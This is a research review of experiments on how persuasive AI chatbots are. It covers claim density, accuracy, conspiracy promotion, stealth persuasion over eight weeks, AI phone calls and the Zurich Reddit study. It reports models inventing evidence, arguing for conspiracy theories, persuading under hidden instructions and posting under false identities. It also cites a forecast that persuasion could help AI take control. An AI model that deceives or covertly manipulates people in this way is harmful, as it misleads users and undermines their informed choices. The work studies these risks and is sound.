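The researchers also estimate that density explains 44% of the variation in persuasion across all the conditions they randomised, and 75% among models with their developers' own post-training. These are percentages of the variation that the conditions explain, not of all the variation in people's answers. For example, people's earlier answers might predict 70% of the variation in their later ones. If also knowing everything about the assigned condition raised this to 71%, and knowing only the expected number of claims raised it to 70.44%, then claims would account for 44% of the difference that conditions make.

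Random assignment supports the conclusion that the information strategy made models more persuasive and made them state more facts. It doesn't show that the extra facts caused the extra persuasion, because the instructions also told the model to cite experts, use analogies, correct misconceptions and build a logical case.

The number of claims does not explain all of the results. In the third experiment, the norms strategy produced almost three times as many claims as the basic instructions, yet it was 0.9 points less persuasive. The reward model added 2.32 points to the effect of the Llama models but only 1.15 claims per conversation. At 0.30 points per claim, those claims would account for about 0.35 points, so the reward model must have improved something else.

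The persuasive gain per added claim also varied. In the second conversation of the first experiment, the information strategy added 6.4 claims and 2.65 points compared with the basic instructions, or 0.41 points per claim. In the third, it added 17.5 claims and 2.81 points, or 0.16 per claim. Additional facts may matter less when there are already many, or much of the benefit may come from parts of the instructions unrelated to the number of facts.

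The same problem appears in comparisons between models. Each cell in the next table gives the figure for the other seven strategies, then the figure for the information strategy. All the figures come from the third experiment.

| Model | Effect in points | Claims per conversation | Share of claims that were accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, August 2024 | 8.5 → 10.4 | 2.9 → 10.9 | 90% → 84% |
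| GPT-4.5 | 10.5 → 15.5 | 8.3 → 22.3 | 82% → 72% |
| GPT-4o, March 2025 | 11.8 → 15.4 | 9.4 → 27.8 | 78% → 62% |
| Grok-3 | 9.0 → 11.8 | 13.0 → 35.3 | 73% → 45% |

Every model became more persuasive and made more claims with the information strategy. But with the other strategies, Grok-3 made more than four times as many claims as the older GPT-4o and was only half a point more persuasive.

The researchers also ran a check that didn't depend on counting claims, using participants' agreement with the statement "I feel like I learned a lot". Strategies with higher agreement tended to be more persuasive (a correlation of 0.90). This supports the idea that people respond to information, but participants answered after the conversation, and changing their minds may have made them feel they had learned more.

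### The loss of accuracy

A version of GPT-4o that could search the web rated every claim from 0 to 100 for accuracy. On the sample of 198 messages, its ratings correlated at 0.84 with the fact-checkers' average. Across all the experiments, the average rating was 77, and 81% of claims scored above 50, the researchers' threshold for accuracy.

In the third experiment, all four models were less accurate under the information strategy. Grok-3's accuracy fell the most, leaving more than half of its claims inaccurate. The newer GPT-4o went from roughly 2 inaccurate claims per conversation to about 11, and from about 7 accurate claims to about 17.

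Some other changes that increased persuasion also reduced accuracy. The reward model lowered the share of accurate claims from the Llama models by 2.2 percentage points, and the newer version of GPT-4o was 12.5 points less accurate than the older one. Training on successful conversations, however, made claims 4.9 points more accurate and left persuasion about the same. Among the open models with identical post-training, the larger ones were both more persuasive and more accurate.

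Accuracy figures from different experiments are hard to compare. Although the second and third experiments used the same set of issues, GPT-4.5's accuracy rose from 70% to 81% between them, and GPT-4o's rose from 80% to 89%. Comparisons within an experiment are safer. In the second, GPT-3.5 was 13 points more accurate than GPT-4.5, a much newer and larger model.

To test whether false claims made the models more persuasive or were a side effect of producing so many facts, the researchers gave the large Llama model either the normal information strategy or instructions to invent evidence whenever this would persuade better than the truth. The instructions to invent evidence changed persuasion by −0.7 points, with an interval from −1.7 to 0.3. This was a weak test, because the share of accurate claims fell by only 2.5 percentage points. Either the model didn't make many more false claims than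 usual, or the checker missed many of them.

The researchers also compared all the randomised conditions and found that, for a given number of claims, conditions with more inaccurate claims were no more persuasive. This fits the idea that inaccuracy is a side effect, but the conditions also differed in many other ways. A more direct test would be to make a model state only verified facts while keeping the number of facts the same.

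### Using all the levers together

A campaign would combine the methods that worked best. To estimate how persuasive that combination would be, Hackenburg and colleagues trained a program to predict persuasion from the language model, its training, its strategy and its use of personal information. They then picked the 500 conversations with the highest predictions. They predicted each conversation's persuasion without using its own outcome, because picking the conversations with the best results would also have favored those that scored high by chance.

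| | Average conversation | 500 conversations with the highest predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Effect on all participants | 9.4 points | 15.9 points |
| Effect on people who initially disagreed | 15.2 points | 26.1 points |
| Claims per conversation | 5.6 | 22.5 |
| Share of claims that were inaccurate | 16% | 30% |

The effect may have been larger on people who disagreed partly because they could move further toward agreement. All these figures are immediate effects on paid participants. If they faded like those of the ordinary GPT-4o conversations, the 15.9 points would shrink to about 6 within a month. The sample wasn't representative of the UK, but weighting the analysis of model size to match the census by age, sex and education made no real difference.

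### Why studies disagree

If the model, its training and the format all matter, studies that combine them differently should get different results. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* looked for this pattern in 12 estimates from seven studies that compared models with human persuaders, with 17,422 participants in total. On average, models and humans were about equally persuasive (a difference of 0.02 standard deviations, p = 0.53). The studies were used to compare models with humans, not with a control group, so this result doesn't mean that either was ineffective.

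About 76% of the variation between the individual estimates reflected real differences between studies rather than chance. The researchers tested three possible explanations for these differences: the model, the format (a single message or a conversation) and the subject (politics, health or something else). None was significant alone, but together they explained 82% of the variation between studies.

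That percentage could be largely due to chance, because the analysis fitted five coefficients for the three factors to only 12 estimates. The factors also overlapped. Every test of a Claude model used conversations and every test of a GPT-3 model used single messages, so the analysis can't separate the effect of newer models from the effect of conversations. Hackenburg and colleagues avoided this problem by randomising the levers within the same experiments.

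## Does supplying more information explain the effect?

In Hackenburg and colleagues' 2025 experiments, the instructions that produced the most factual claims also tended to persuade the most, but nobody randomised the number of claims. The results suggest a hypothesis with two parts. Language models persuade mainly by quickly supplying many factual claims that bear on the issue, and other rhetorical choices, such as telling a story or appealing to someone's values, matter much less. A message with more facts is usually longer too, and may seem more thorough or trustworthy, so other accounts fit the same results. They make different predictions:

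| Account | What should increase persuasion | What should make little difference |
|---|---|---|
| Number of claims | More relevant facts in the same number of words | Padding without new facts |
| Length | More words, with or without new facts | Packing more facts into the same space |
| Fluency | Clearer or more confident wording of the same facts | More facts in the same style |
| Perceived effort | Signs that someone worked hard on the reply | More facts that seem to have cost no effort |
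| Trust | Reasons to think the source honest or expert | More facts from a source the reader distrusts |
| Quality of a few claims | Replacing a weak claim with a strong one | Adding weak claims to a strong one |

### Taking the facts away

One test is to stop a model from using facts. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues did this in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (2025), a series of experiments during the 2024 US presidential election and the 2025 national elections in Canada and Poland. In the US experiment, more than 2,000 people talked for about six minutes with a chatbot that favoured either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump, according to *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025).

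AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026) reports that the Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris on a 100-point scale, about four times the effect of adverts that researchers tested during the 2016 and 2020 elections. The Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters by 1.5 points. Among 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles, chatbots moved opposition voters by about 10 points.

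Lin and colleagues coded the conversations for 27 strategies, which came from earlier research or from suggestions by OpenAI's o1 model. Politeness and evidence were the most common, but that doesn't necessarily mean they were effective. A more informative test prevented the model from using facts, and AIhub reports that this made it far less persuasive.

*Just the Facts* reports an experiment with a similar restriction. Participants named a conspiracy theory they believed, and GPT-4 argued against it. A normal conversation lowered belief by 10.9 points on a 0–100 scale. When instructed to persuade without evidence or reasoned argument, the model lowered belief by only 3.8 points. Adjusted for initial belief, the difference was 7.2 points (95% interval 2.8 to 11.4).

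Restrictions like these affect more than the facts a model uses. Chen and colleagues point out that forbidding facts may make a model worse at conversation in general. In *Just the Facts*, the restricted model also told many more stories and made more appeals to empathy. These experiments therefore show that arguments with evidence are more persuasive than arguments without it, but they don't show that adding more facts to an argument that already has some makes it more persuasive.

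Another condition in *Just the Facts* comes closer to testing the effect of quantity. Telling the model to be as brief as possible while still persuading cut its output from 1,226 words per conversation to 588, and its claims from 26.2 to 17.7. Belief fell by 13.8 points, slightly more than in the normal conversation. This is evidence against the idea that length explains the effect, and suggests that a model can drop a third of its claims without becoming much less persuasive. But the brief version contained more claims per 100 words (3.0 against 2.1), and the experiment could reliably detect only differences of at least 6 or 7 points.

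Trust matters too, though it doesn't seem to be the main explanation. Across three experiments on conspiracy beliefs with 2,594 people, each extra point of trust in AI on a seven-point scale went with a 2.1-point larger effect. Even people with low trust in AI moved 10.7 points further than a control group. In *Just the Facts*, warning participants that the AI would try to change their minds made no detectable difference, and Nature Asia notes that Lin and colleagues' participants also knew the AI would try to persuade them. But *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) found that disclosing persuasive intent reduced persuasion on policy issues. The chatbot in that study made about two claims per message, nearly three times the rate in Hackenburg and colleagues' 2025 experiments, so trust still mattered when the chatbot supplied many facts.

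### A model held to human speed

Researchers can also limit how much a model writes. In their 2026 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues compared AI with human persuaders in 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. Most conversations were about one of ten British policies, and the models used the information strategy that had worked best in 2025.

Among the human persuaders, 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants raised agreement by 7.2 points over the control group, and 19 professional canvassers raised it by 6.9. The most persuasive were 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues, were paid for about eight hours of research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

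Afterwards, 43 of the debaters returned for two four-hour coaching sessions. They could practise against the AI, see how much each of their earlier conversations had persuaded the other person, and look up what the AI would have written at any point. Meanwhile, the researchers gave some participants a slowed-down AI whose message lengths and response times were set to match the debaters' averages.

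| Persuader | Words per message | Seconds per message | Claims per conversation | Effect in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debaters before coaching | 54 | 95 | about 3 | 8.3 |
| Debaters after coaching | 59 | 110 | about 4.6 | 9.7 |
| AI at human speed and length | 55 | 92 | about 12 | about 9.7 |
| AI without limits | 294 | under 1 | about 37 | about 13.9 |

The debaters' claim counts are calculated from the reported increase of 1.6 claims, or 54%.

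The slowed AI tied with the coached debaters (a difference of 0.0 points, with an interval from −1.7 to 1.6) and was 4.2 points less persuasive than the unlimited AI. This doesn't show that the lost information caused the drop, because the limits also changed the length and speed of the replies. A 55-word message has room for only a few facts, and over a whole conversation the AI's output fell from roughly 1,900 words to 350 while its claims fell from 37 to 12. The limits also added a minute and a half before each reply. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that long, rapid messages may leave people less opportunity to think of objections, so speed could matter by itself.

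Several other results support the number of claims as the explanation. The limits lowered participants' ratings of argument strength and learning by about 12 points each, but their ratings of enjoyment and feeling understood by only 6 or 7. In an analysis that included both claims and words, claims were more strongly associated with persuasion. Confident wording didn't explain the AI's advantage, since the AI used fewer emphatic words than people did. Across 13 groups of persuaders, the logarithm of the number of claims predicted 89% of the variation in average effects. Most of these results are associations, though, and ratings given afterwards may partly reflect how convinced participants already were.

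The number of claims alone doesn't easily explain the tie between the slowed AI and the coached debaters. Going from 12 claims to 37 added 4.2 points, or about 2.6 points for each doubling. At that rate, the slowed AI should have won by about 3.6 points, because it made more than twice as many claims as the debaters. The debaters may have chosen better claims, or writing like people may have helped them.

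In Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, the AI researcher Jillian Fisher calls it an open question why facts make chatbots more persuasive but not humans. In the 2026 experiments, however, human persuaders who made more claims tended to persuade more. Coaching raised the number of claims debaters made by half, but raised their effect by only 1.0 point (−0.5 to 2.5). The rate of 2.6 points per doubling would predict a gain of 1.6. The interval includes both that gain and zero, so the experiment doesn't settle whether the extra claims helped.

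Hackenburg and colleagues offer three reasons why more claims might help. Each claim might add a little, a long list might look like a strong case, or more claims might raise the chance of including one that matters to the person reading. To illustrate the third reason, suppose each claim has a 5% chance of being one that would change a given person's mind. Twelve claims then have a 46% chance of including at least one that would, and 37 claims have an 85% chance. If the third reason is correct, a persuader who could guess the right claim would need only that one.

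When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4. The AI kept at least as large a share of its effect as the humans did. If it had worked merely by overwhelming people, its effect would probably have faded faster than theirs.

Claude Opus 4.6 also raised more money for Save the Children than professional canvassers did. Participants talked with one or the other, then could donate any part of a £1 bonus. The AI, which was instructed to explain what donations achieve, raised the average gift by 21 pence over the control group, compared with 7 pence for the canvassers. But participants also rated the AI higher for stirring emotion, encouraging commitment and helping them plan to give, so the facts it supplied may not fully explain the difference.

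### When an information prompt backfires

Telling a model to use more facts doesn't always make it more persuasive. Chen and colleagues tested seven leading models, comparing the information instructions from Hackenburg and colleagues with a plain request to persuade. The first experiment had 12,988 participants and covered a $15 minimum wage and whether immigrants living in the US illegally should pay the lower in-state college fees. The second had 6,157 participants and covered the same issues, but it used mostly newer models and had them argue against each participant's existing view. The table shows how many percentage points each chatbot added to the share of people on its side, compared with a placebo group.

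| Experiment and model | Plain instructions | Information instructions |
|---|---|---|
| First, Claude Sonnet 4 | 18.5 | 19.2 |
| First, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 16.4 | 18.2 |
| First, GPT-4.1 | 17.1 | 12.7 |
| First, Grok 4 | 14.8 | 15.6 |
| Second, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.4 | 20.3 |
| Second, Gemini 3 | 15.9 | 13.6 |
| Second, GPT-5 | 20.4 | 11.0 |
| Second, Grok 4 | 10.4 | 13.7 |

In the first experiment, the information instructions did slightly better overall on the minimum wage (13.9 against 13.3) and slightly worse on college fees (19.6 against 21.0). These figures count only people who ended up on one side or the other. On the full five-point scale of agreement, the information instructions did better on both issues in both experiments, but only by about 1 point on average after conversion to a 0–100 scale, compared with a gain of 2.3 points in the 2025 experiments. Both GPT models did worse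 with the information instructions on both measures.

The two sets of instructions differ in more than information. Only the plain version asked for concise replies. The information version told the model to hide its aim, play a canvasser and avoid emotional appeals. The survey also moved participants on after 500 seconds, which may have penalised long replies. GPT-5 wrote a median of 1,096 words per conversation, while the other models in the second experiment wrote between 562 and 769.

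To find out what the models did differently, Chen and colleagues let a model propose the strategies instead of starting from a fixed list:

1. GPT-5 mini read ten conversations from each of two conditions, such as GPT-5 with plain and with information instructions. It knew which condition had persuaded more and suggested three likely causes.
2. The researchers repeated this with new batches of conversations, kept the causes that recurred and merged similar ones. After they had compared five pairs of conditions, ten strategies remained.
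3. GPT-5.2 rated all 4,790 conversations from 1 to 5 on each strategy.

A research assistant checked 100 conversations. The two sets of ratings correlated at 0.91 for calls to action and 0.88 for the use of sources and numbers, but at only 0.11 for hedging.

GPT-5 did follow the information instructions, and its rating for sources and numbers rose from 1.8 to 4.8. But its ratings fell from 4.0 to 2.8 for asking about the person's situation, from 3.0 to 2.2 for moral appeals and from 1.8 to 1.2 for calls to action. Claude's rating for asking about the person's situation fell only from 3.8 to 3.5. GPT-5 may therefore have become less persuasive because it replaced more of what had worked with facts.

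Across all conversations, the rating for sources and numbers had almost no association with attitude change. Calls to action, such as urging someone to contact a representative, had the strongest association, but the attitude change may have come first. In one transcript that Chen and colleagues print, the chatbot urges the participant to contact representatives just after remarking that they agree. Similarly, conversations with more rebuttals were less persuasive, perhaps because models rebut people who resist. The rating for sources and numbers also measures how prominent they were, not how many relevant claims the model made.

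### Do the claims have to be true?

People seem to be poor at spotting false claims during a conversation. In the 2026 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with participants' sense that the persuader had lied. The total number of claims also predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did.

A persuader allowed to lie could therefore do as well as one who tells the truth. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) tested this in four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Participants named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and the researchers randomly assigned a model to argue for or against it. An automatic fact-check classed 91% of the theories in the first three experiments as false. The researchers allowed the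 model to invent evidence in the first two experiments and instructed it to make accurate and truthful arguments in the third.

| Model | Change in belief when it argued for the theory | Change when it argued against | False claims when arguing for | False claims when arguing against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without safeguards | +13.6 points | −12.1 points | 26.5% | 11.8% |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% | 4.5% |
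| Standard GPT-4o, told to be accurate | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% | 4.0% |

Without the accuracy instruction, the model was on average about as persuasive when arguing for a theory as when arguing against it, but arguing against it produced more very large changes. In the first experiment, 16% of participants who heard the case against a theory moved by 40 points or more, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it.

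The accuracy instruction cut the effect of arguing for conspiracy theories by 7.3 points, or nearly two-thirds. The number of checkable claims stayed at about 12 per conversation, so a change in the number of claims can't explain the loss. In 15% of conversations, the model didn't argue for the theory as instructed, and belief fell by 14.4 points. When it did argue for the theory, it kept 64% of the standard model's effect, or about 7.6 points. Roughly 4 points of the loss therefore came from weaker persuasion, and 3 from the conversations in which the model didn't argue for the theory.

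The comparison isn't randomised, because the accuracy instruction was tested on a separate sample whose average age was 48 instead of 59. Arguing against the theories had similar effects in both samples, which suggests that the difference between them didn't matter much. It's less clear why the accuracy instruction weakened arguments for the theories. Participants may have sensed the difference in accuracy, but there is also less good evidence for a false theory, so a model that can't invent evidence has to use weaker claims.

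A model can mislead with true claims by picking suggestive facts and leaving out the context that explains them. In the most accurate quarter of the conversations in favour of a conspiracy theory, belief still rose by 10.7 points in the first experiment and 11.5 in the second. A higher share of false claims also didn't guarantee more persuasion. In the fourth experiment, where models again had permission to lie, 41% of Claude Opus 4.6's claims for the theories were false, compared with 89% of Gemini 3 Pro's. Yet Claude raised belief by 23 points and Gemini by 16. GPT-5.2 mostly argued against the theories despite its instructions, and belief fell by 14 points.

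In the first experiment, a second conversation that corrected the false claims reversed the damage, at least immediately. It lowered belief by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below where it had started. Arguing for a theory raised belief in it but had little effect on what people said they would post online, while arguing against a theory had a large effect on what they said they would post.

### An experiment to separate the explanations

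No experiment so far has varied the number, length, accuracy and relevance of claims independently. One could do so with single messages about the plastics ban. A few days beforehand, participants would rate the ban from 0 to 100 and write down their main doubt about it. Each would then read one of 16 versions, which combine these four choices:

| Feature | One version | Other version |
|---|---|---|
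| Number of claims | 4 | 12 |
| Length | 200 words | 400 words |
| Accuracy | All claims true | Half of them false |
| Relevance | Claims address the participant's doubt | Claims address someone else's doubt |

Messages with few claims would need extra words that explain their facts without adding new ones. Researchers can vary relevance without changing the quality of the claims by giving the same facts to different people. Evidence that recycling catches too little plastic is relevant to someone who trusts recycling, but not to someone who worries about shopkeepers.

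Researchers can make a false claim by changing a detail in a true one, such as the town or the year, and check that people who don't know the facts find both versions equally convincing. This separates the effect of falsehood from the effect of stronger or weaker evidence, which the accuracy instruction in the conspiracy experiments couldn't do. Everyone who read a false claim would get a correction immediately after answering the final question.

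If the number of claims matters, messages with 12 claims should persuade more than messages with 4 at both lengths, and the difference should be larger when the claims are relevant. If length matters, 400-word messages should persuade more than 200-word messages that make the same claims. To test quality, researchers could first measure each claim's effect on other readers, then give some people the 4 strongest claims and others a random 4. If the strongest 4 persuade as well as all 12, the quality of the claims matters more than their number. A randomly assigned note about how long the message took to prepare would test perceived effort, which none of these experiments isolated.

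As in the earlier calculations, detecting a 1-point effect of one feature takes about 7,100 readers. Detecting a 1-point interaction, such as extra claims helping more when they are relevant, takes about 28,200, or roughly 1,760 per version, plus a control group. The researchers could then repeat the test in conversation, using a chatbot that gives a fixed number of facts from the same list at each turn, with a word limit and a set delay.

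## Whether survey results hold in ordinary use

Even an experiment that separated the effects of more claims, longer messages and better evidence would measure them on people who had agreed to take part. In survey experiments, researchers pay participants for their attention and choose the topic. Nobody argues the other side, and researchers usually ask the final question minutes after the persuasion. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch point out in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026) that most research on AI persuasion relies on this "enforced exposure".

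In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026), 2,144 Americans talked with GPT-4.1 about a mistaken belief they held on economic policy. A short message saying that the model was biased against the participant's own party reduced the model's persuasive effect by 28%. Outside an experiment, an opponent could repeat the warning for weeks and also answer the model's arguments, which might reduce the effect further. Persuasion also fades over time, as Hackenburg and colleagues found when they questioned participants again a month later.

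### Reach, engagement and lasting effect

What a campaign gains from a persuasive chatbot depends on three quantities:

Votes gained = people reached × share who engage × lasting effect on those who engage

Suppose a campaign reaches a million voters, and its chatbot raises election-day support by 4 percentage points (an invented figure) among those who talk to it. Some real figures show how many people engage. Researchers at Yale placed Facebook adverts offering people $1 to discuss politics with an AI. The adverts reached 8,000 people, and 73 of them exchanged at least two rounds of messages, according to 虎嗅网's *AI的说服靠的不是懂你，是把你淹没* (2026), a Chinese summary of a news feature in *Science*. In the 2026 US midterm elections, one campaign's chatbots got a reply from 1.7% of the voters it targeted, according to Tadepalli's *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (2026), which cites CBS News' *Campaign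 texts, now powered by AI*.

| Who engages | Share | Votes gained per million people reached |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone, as in a survey experiment | 100% | 40,000 |
| As many as replied to the campaign's texts | 1.7% | 680 |
| As many as talked after seeing the Yale adverts | 0.9% | 365 |

The second row is generous, because even a one-word reply counts. Only 10% to 20% of people who replied stayed engaged for an hour or more. Doubling the chatbot's persuasiveness would double the votes in every row, but a campaign starting from 0.9% would gain far more by finding people who will talk to it.

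The calculation also assumes that people who choose to talk to a model respond like survey participants. Those who choose to may be easier to persuade because they are curious, or harder because people who seek out politics tend to have firm opinions.

### Eight weeks with a chatbot

Yamil Velez, Julian Nikolovski and Joshua Kalla measured all three quantities together in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They tested what would happen if a company secretly told its chatbot to promote a political view. They built their own chatbot service, with web search, voice and a phone app, and emailed invitations to nearly 5 million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. After participants had spent four weeks getting to know the service, the researchers randomly assigned 3,160 of them to three groups for eight weeks.

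| Group | People | Chatbot during the eight weeks | Conversation in the final survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 1,106 | Ordinary | About autumn |
| Stealth | 1,422 | Argued against the participant's view when the topic came up naturally | About autumn |
| Single conversation | 632 | Ordinary | Openly argued against the participant's view |

The topic was universal basic income, a regular, unconditional payment to everyone. The researchers chose it because few Americans have fixed opinions on it and it relates to everyday questions about jobs and money. The model's hidden instructions were to raise the topic at most once per conversation, in one or two sentences, and only if an opening arose.

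In the final survey, 2,566 people rated their agreement with three statements about basic income. Those in the single-conversation group answered again after their chat. The last column treats the statement about a $1,500 monthly payment as a ballot proposal.

| Persuasion | Effect in standard deviations (95% interval) | Effect on "votes" in percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Eight weeks of stealth | 0.034 (0.00 to 0.07) | 1 (−1.6 to 3.7) |
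| One open conversation | 0.36 (0.31 to 0.41) | 21 (16.9 to 24.9) |

If answers on a 0–100 scale had a standard deviation of 25, these effects would be about 0.9 and 9 points. The open conversation was therefore about as persuasive as the conversations in the large British experiments, so the participants were probably not just unusually stubborn.

The stealth effect is small but imprecisely estimated, with an interval from zero to about a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. The researchers had predicted the direction and used a one-sided test, which gave p = 0.025. A two-sided test would put the result at the usual threshold of 0.05. Seven weekly surveys during the eight weeks found no significant effect and no clear sign of growth. The estimate for votes is less precise, and its interval includes a gain of 3 percentage points, which could decide many elections.

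### How often the topic came up

The researchers had expected nearly everyone in the stealth group to encounter the topic, but after five weeks only a third had. They then added an economics story to the daily news digest and suggested economic questions on the home page for all three groups. By the end, the chatbot had mentioned basic income at least once to 60% of the stealth group and had argued its assigned side to 44%. The chatbot raised the topic in about 3.4% of conversations.

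There would have been even fewer opportunities for it with other political topics, because they came up less often. Economic problems came up in 1.8% of conversations, the war in Iran in 0.7%, immigration in 0.3% and abortion in 0.04%.

The rarity of these conversations explains only part of the weak result. Among people who completed the final survey, assignment to the stealth group raised the share who heard the chatbot argue its side by 51 percentage points. Dividing the group's overall effect of 0.034 standard deviations by 0.51 gives an effect of about 0.07 standard deviations (95% interval 0 to 0.14) among people who heard the argument because of their assignment. This assumes that the hidden instructions changed opinions only through those conversations. If each of those conversations had changed opinions as much as the open conversation did (0.36 standard deviations), the stealth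 group would have moved by 0.51 × 0.36, or 0.18 standard deviations, about five times as far as it did.

One likely reason is that the messages were short. The sentences that named basic income totaled a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open chat. Another is that some of the effect had already faded. The estimate was 0.099 among people who, in the last 24 hours, had written something that could prompt the topic, and 0.059 among those who had done so in the last week. People were not randomly assigned to these groups, so the comparison only suggests that the effect faded.

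The tenfold difference between the two kinds of persuasion would also be smaller on election day, because the researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately, before it could fade. They had planned a follow-up survey four weeks later but cancelled it because the stealth effect was so small. If 40% of the open conversation's effect lasted a month, as with GPT-4o in Britain, that effect would shrink to 0.14, about four times the stealth effect.

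An earlier test on the same service shows this kind of decline. The researchers paid participants to discuss social media with a chatbot that secretly defended it or gave a balanced account. The one-sided version moved opinions 0.17 standard deviations further than the balanced one. Three weeks later the difference was 0.10, and in the final survey, about nine weeks after the instructions had ended, it was 0.03.

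More frequent persuasion didn't clearly increase the effect either. The researchers replayed each person's earlier conversations to predict how many openings the chatbot would get to persuade them. The third of participants with the most predicted openings had 1.87 persuasive conversations on average, compared with 0.78 for the third with the fewest. The effect was no larger in the first group, but this is a weak test because the groups differed by only about one short conversation. The interval for the extra effect, −0.045 to 0.038, is also wide enough to include a change as large as the average effect itself.

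The model argued more strongly for basic income than against it, although its instructions for the two sides differed only in direction. It often admitted the policy's benefits before arguing against it, but when arguing in favour it mentioned no drawbacks and brought the topic up more often. Opponents moved 0.057 standard deviations towards the policy, while supporters moved 0.022 away from it. The experiment can't separate the effect of the concessions from that of the extra conversations.

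### What the experiment leaves open

People noticed even this restrained attempt to persuade them, though a company could try harder. Compared with the control group, the stealth group was somewhat more likely to say the chatbot was biased and trying to persuade them, and somewhat less willing to recommend it or keep using it. Each difference was just over a tenth of a standard deviation. The stealth group's actual use didn't fall measurably during the study.

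The researchers changed only the chatbot's instructions. A company could also train the model to persuade or feed it biased search results. It could promote a general left-wing or right-wing view across many topics, which would give the chatbot more chances to persuade users but also make the bias easier for outsiders to detect. Participants knew the study might expose them to persuasion, which may have made them wary. But they also earned $4 for each week with at least ten conversations, which probably gave the chatbot more chances to persuade them than it would get in ordinary use.

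The chatbot in this study always waited for an opening, whereas a campaign can start the conversation, choose whom to contact and come back to people who reply. NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* (2026) describes bots that imitate candidates in text conversations with thousands of voters at once and record what each voter wants so that later messages can use it. The field experiment doesn't show what such a campaign would achieve, or what an AI agent could do if it had a reason to contact someone every day.

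### When the AI makes the call

Ethan Busby and colleagues at Brigham Young and Purdue universities published a study in *PNAS* in which an AI phoned about 4,300 American adults to discuss a topic the researchers had chosen. They recruited participants through the survey company Verasight in May and June 2025, as Dolan (2026) reports in *Researchers used AI phone calls to test whether male voices are more*. Each participant first answered three questions about government spending on national defence and three about spending on aid to the poor. The researchers then randomly assigned each person one of the two issues and a caller with a male or female voice.

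*Эксперимент с ИИ-звонками* (Век, 2026), a Russian news report, adds that the calls lasted two to three minutes and used 14 synthetic voices. GPT-4o asked for the participant's position and then gave several arguments against it. Participants knew beforehand that they would deal with an AI, but the caller didn't introduce itself as one.

Opinions moved towards the caller's side on average, and the gender of the voice made no meaningful difference overall. The effect of a voice's gender is hard to test with human callers, because men and women may also choose different words, but in this experiment every voice used the same instructions. Opinions moved further on defence than on aid to the poor. Women's opinions moved further than men's, but the researchers couldn't randomise the listener's gender, so another difference between the two groups may explain this.

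*The Sound of Persuasion*, the team's summary, also reports that female voices were less persuasive when they took positions that went against gender stereotypes. The effect was small and came from an exploratory analysis. Splitting 4,300 people by voice, issue and side of the argument leaves only about 540 in each group, so the result needs to be repeated with more people.

People in survey experiments have agreed to take part, but a voter who gets an unexpected call from an AI can hang up. To measure the effect of calls in a real campaign, researchers could randomly choose which voters on the campaign's list the AI calls, then survey the whole list a month later, including people who never answered. The difference between voters chosen for a call and the rest would reflect how many people answered, how much they engaged and whether the effect lasted.

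### How much danger remains?

Tadepalli argues that real-world persuasion by AI has so far been negligible. US campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated adverts in the 2026 midterms. Republicans spent about 90% of that, yet polls in key races underestimated Democrats by about four points. None of the five foreign influence operations in OpenAI's first report on the subject scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far they spread.

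The election results are weak evidence for Tadepalli's view, because Republicans might have done even worse without the adverts and a video made with AI is very different from a conversation. The low reply rates and the field experiment support the view much better, because they measure whether persuasion reaches people at all.

Other researchers doubt that AI will become much more persuasive. According to 虎嗅网, the Stanford sociologist Robb Willer thinks that people's openness to persuasion is already closer to its ceiling than its floor. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan points out that earlier communication technologies caused similar alarm, much of it exaggerated. Simon expects attention to remain a bottleneck for the foreseeable future.

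Even some people who see a serious danger in AI persuasion accept much of this. In *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (2026), Linch places today's AI somewhere between an average person and an average professional at influencing people in general. In *Why I worry about superhuman AI persuasion* (2026), Linch argues that AI could soon persuade people better than the best humans can, and that this ability would be important in many of the most likely ways for AI to take control from people. Experiments with current systems can't refute this forecast because it is about future ones.

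Lisa Argyle's concern is more immediate. Science News quotes her calling persuasive political falsehoods from chatbots "a fundamental threat to the legitimacy of democratic governance". David Rand, who worked on the election experiments, takes a middle position. He told AIhub that it is hard to get people to engage with a chatbot, but that chatbots will become increasingly important in campaigns.

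The two sides mostly disagree about whether engagement will stay low. In the last week of September 2026, requests for a voting recommendation made up about 0.01% of American conversations with Claude, according to Anthropic figures that Velez and colleagues cite. That share is tiny, but it would still amount to about 10,000 of every 100 million conversations, and the people asking are already giving the attention that campaigns struggle to get.

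### The Reddit experiment

Over several months in 2024 and 2025, researchers from the University of Zurich had language models post more than 1,700 comments on ChangeMyView, the Reddit forum for people who want their opinions challenged. They did not tell the forum's users. For some replies, another model first guessed the original poster's age, gender and politics from their earlier posts. The accounts also used false identities, including, according to Linch, a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter.

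The researchers informed the forum's moderators only afterwards. The moderators told users in April 2025 and complained to the university, pointing out that the forum's rules banned undisclosed AI comments. The university's ethics committee had advised the researchers to follow the platform's rules and inform participants as far as possible, but its advice wasn't binding. After the protests, the university formally warned the lead researcher, and the team decided not to publish the study.

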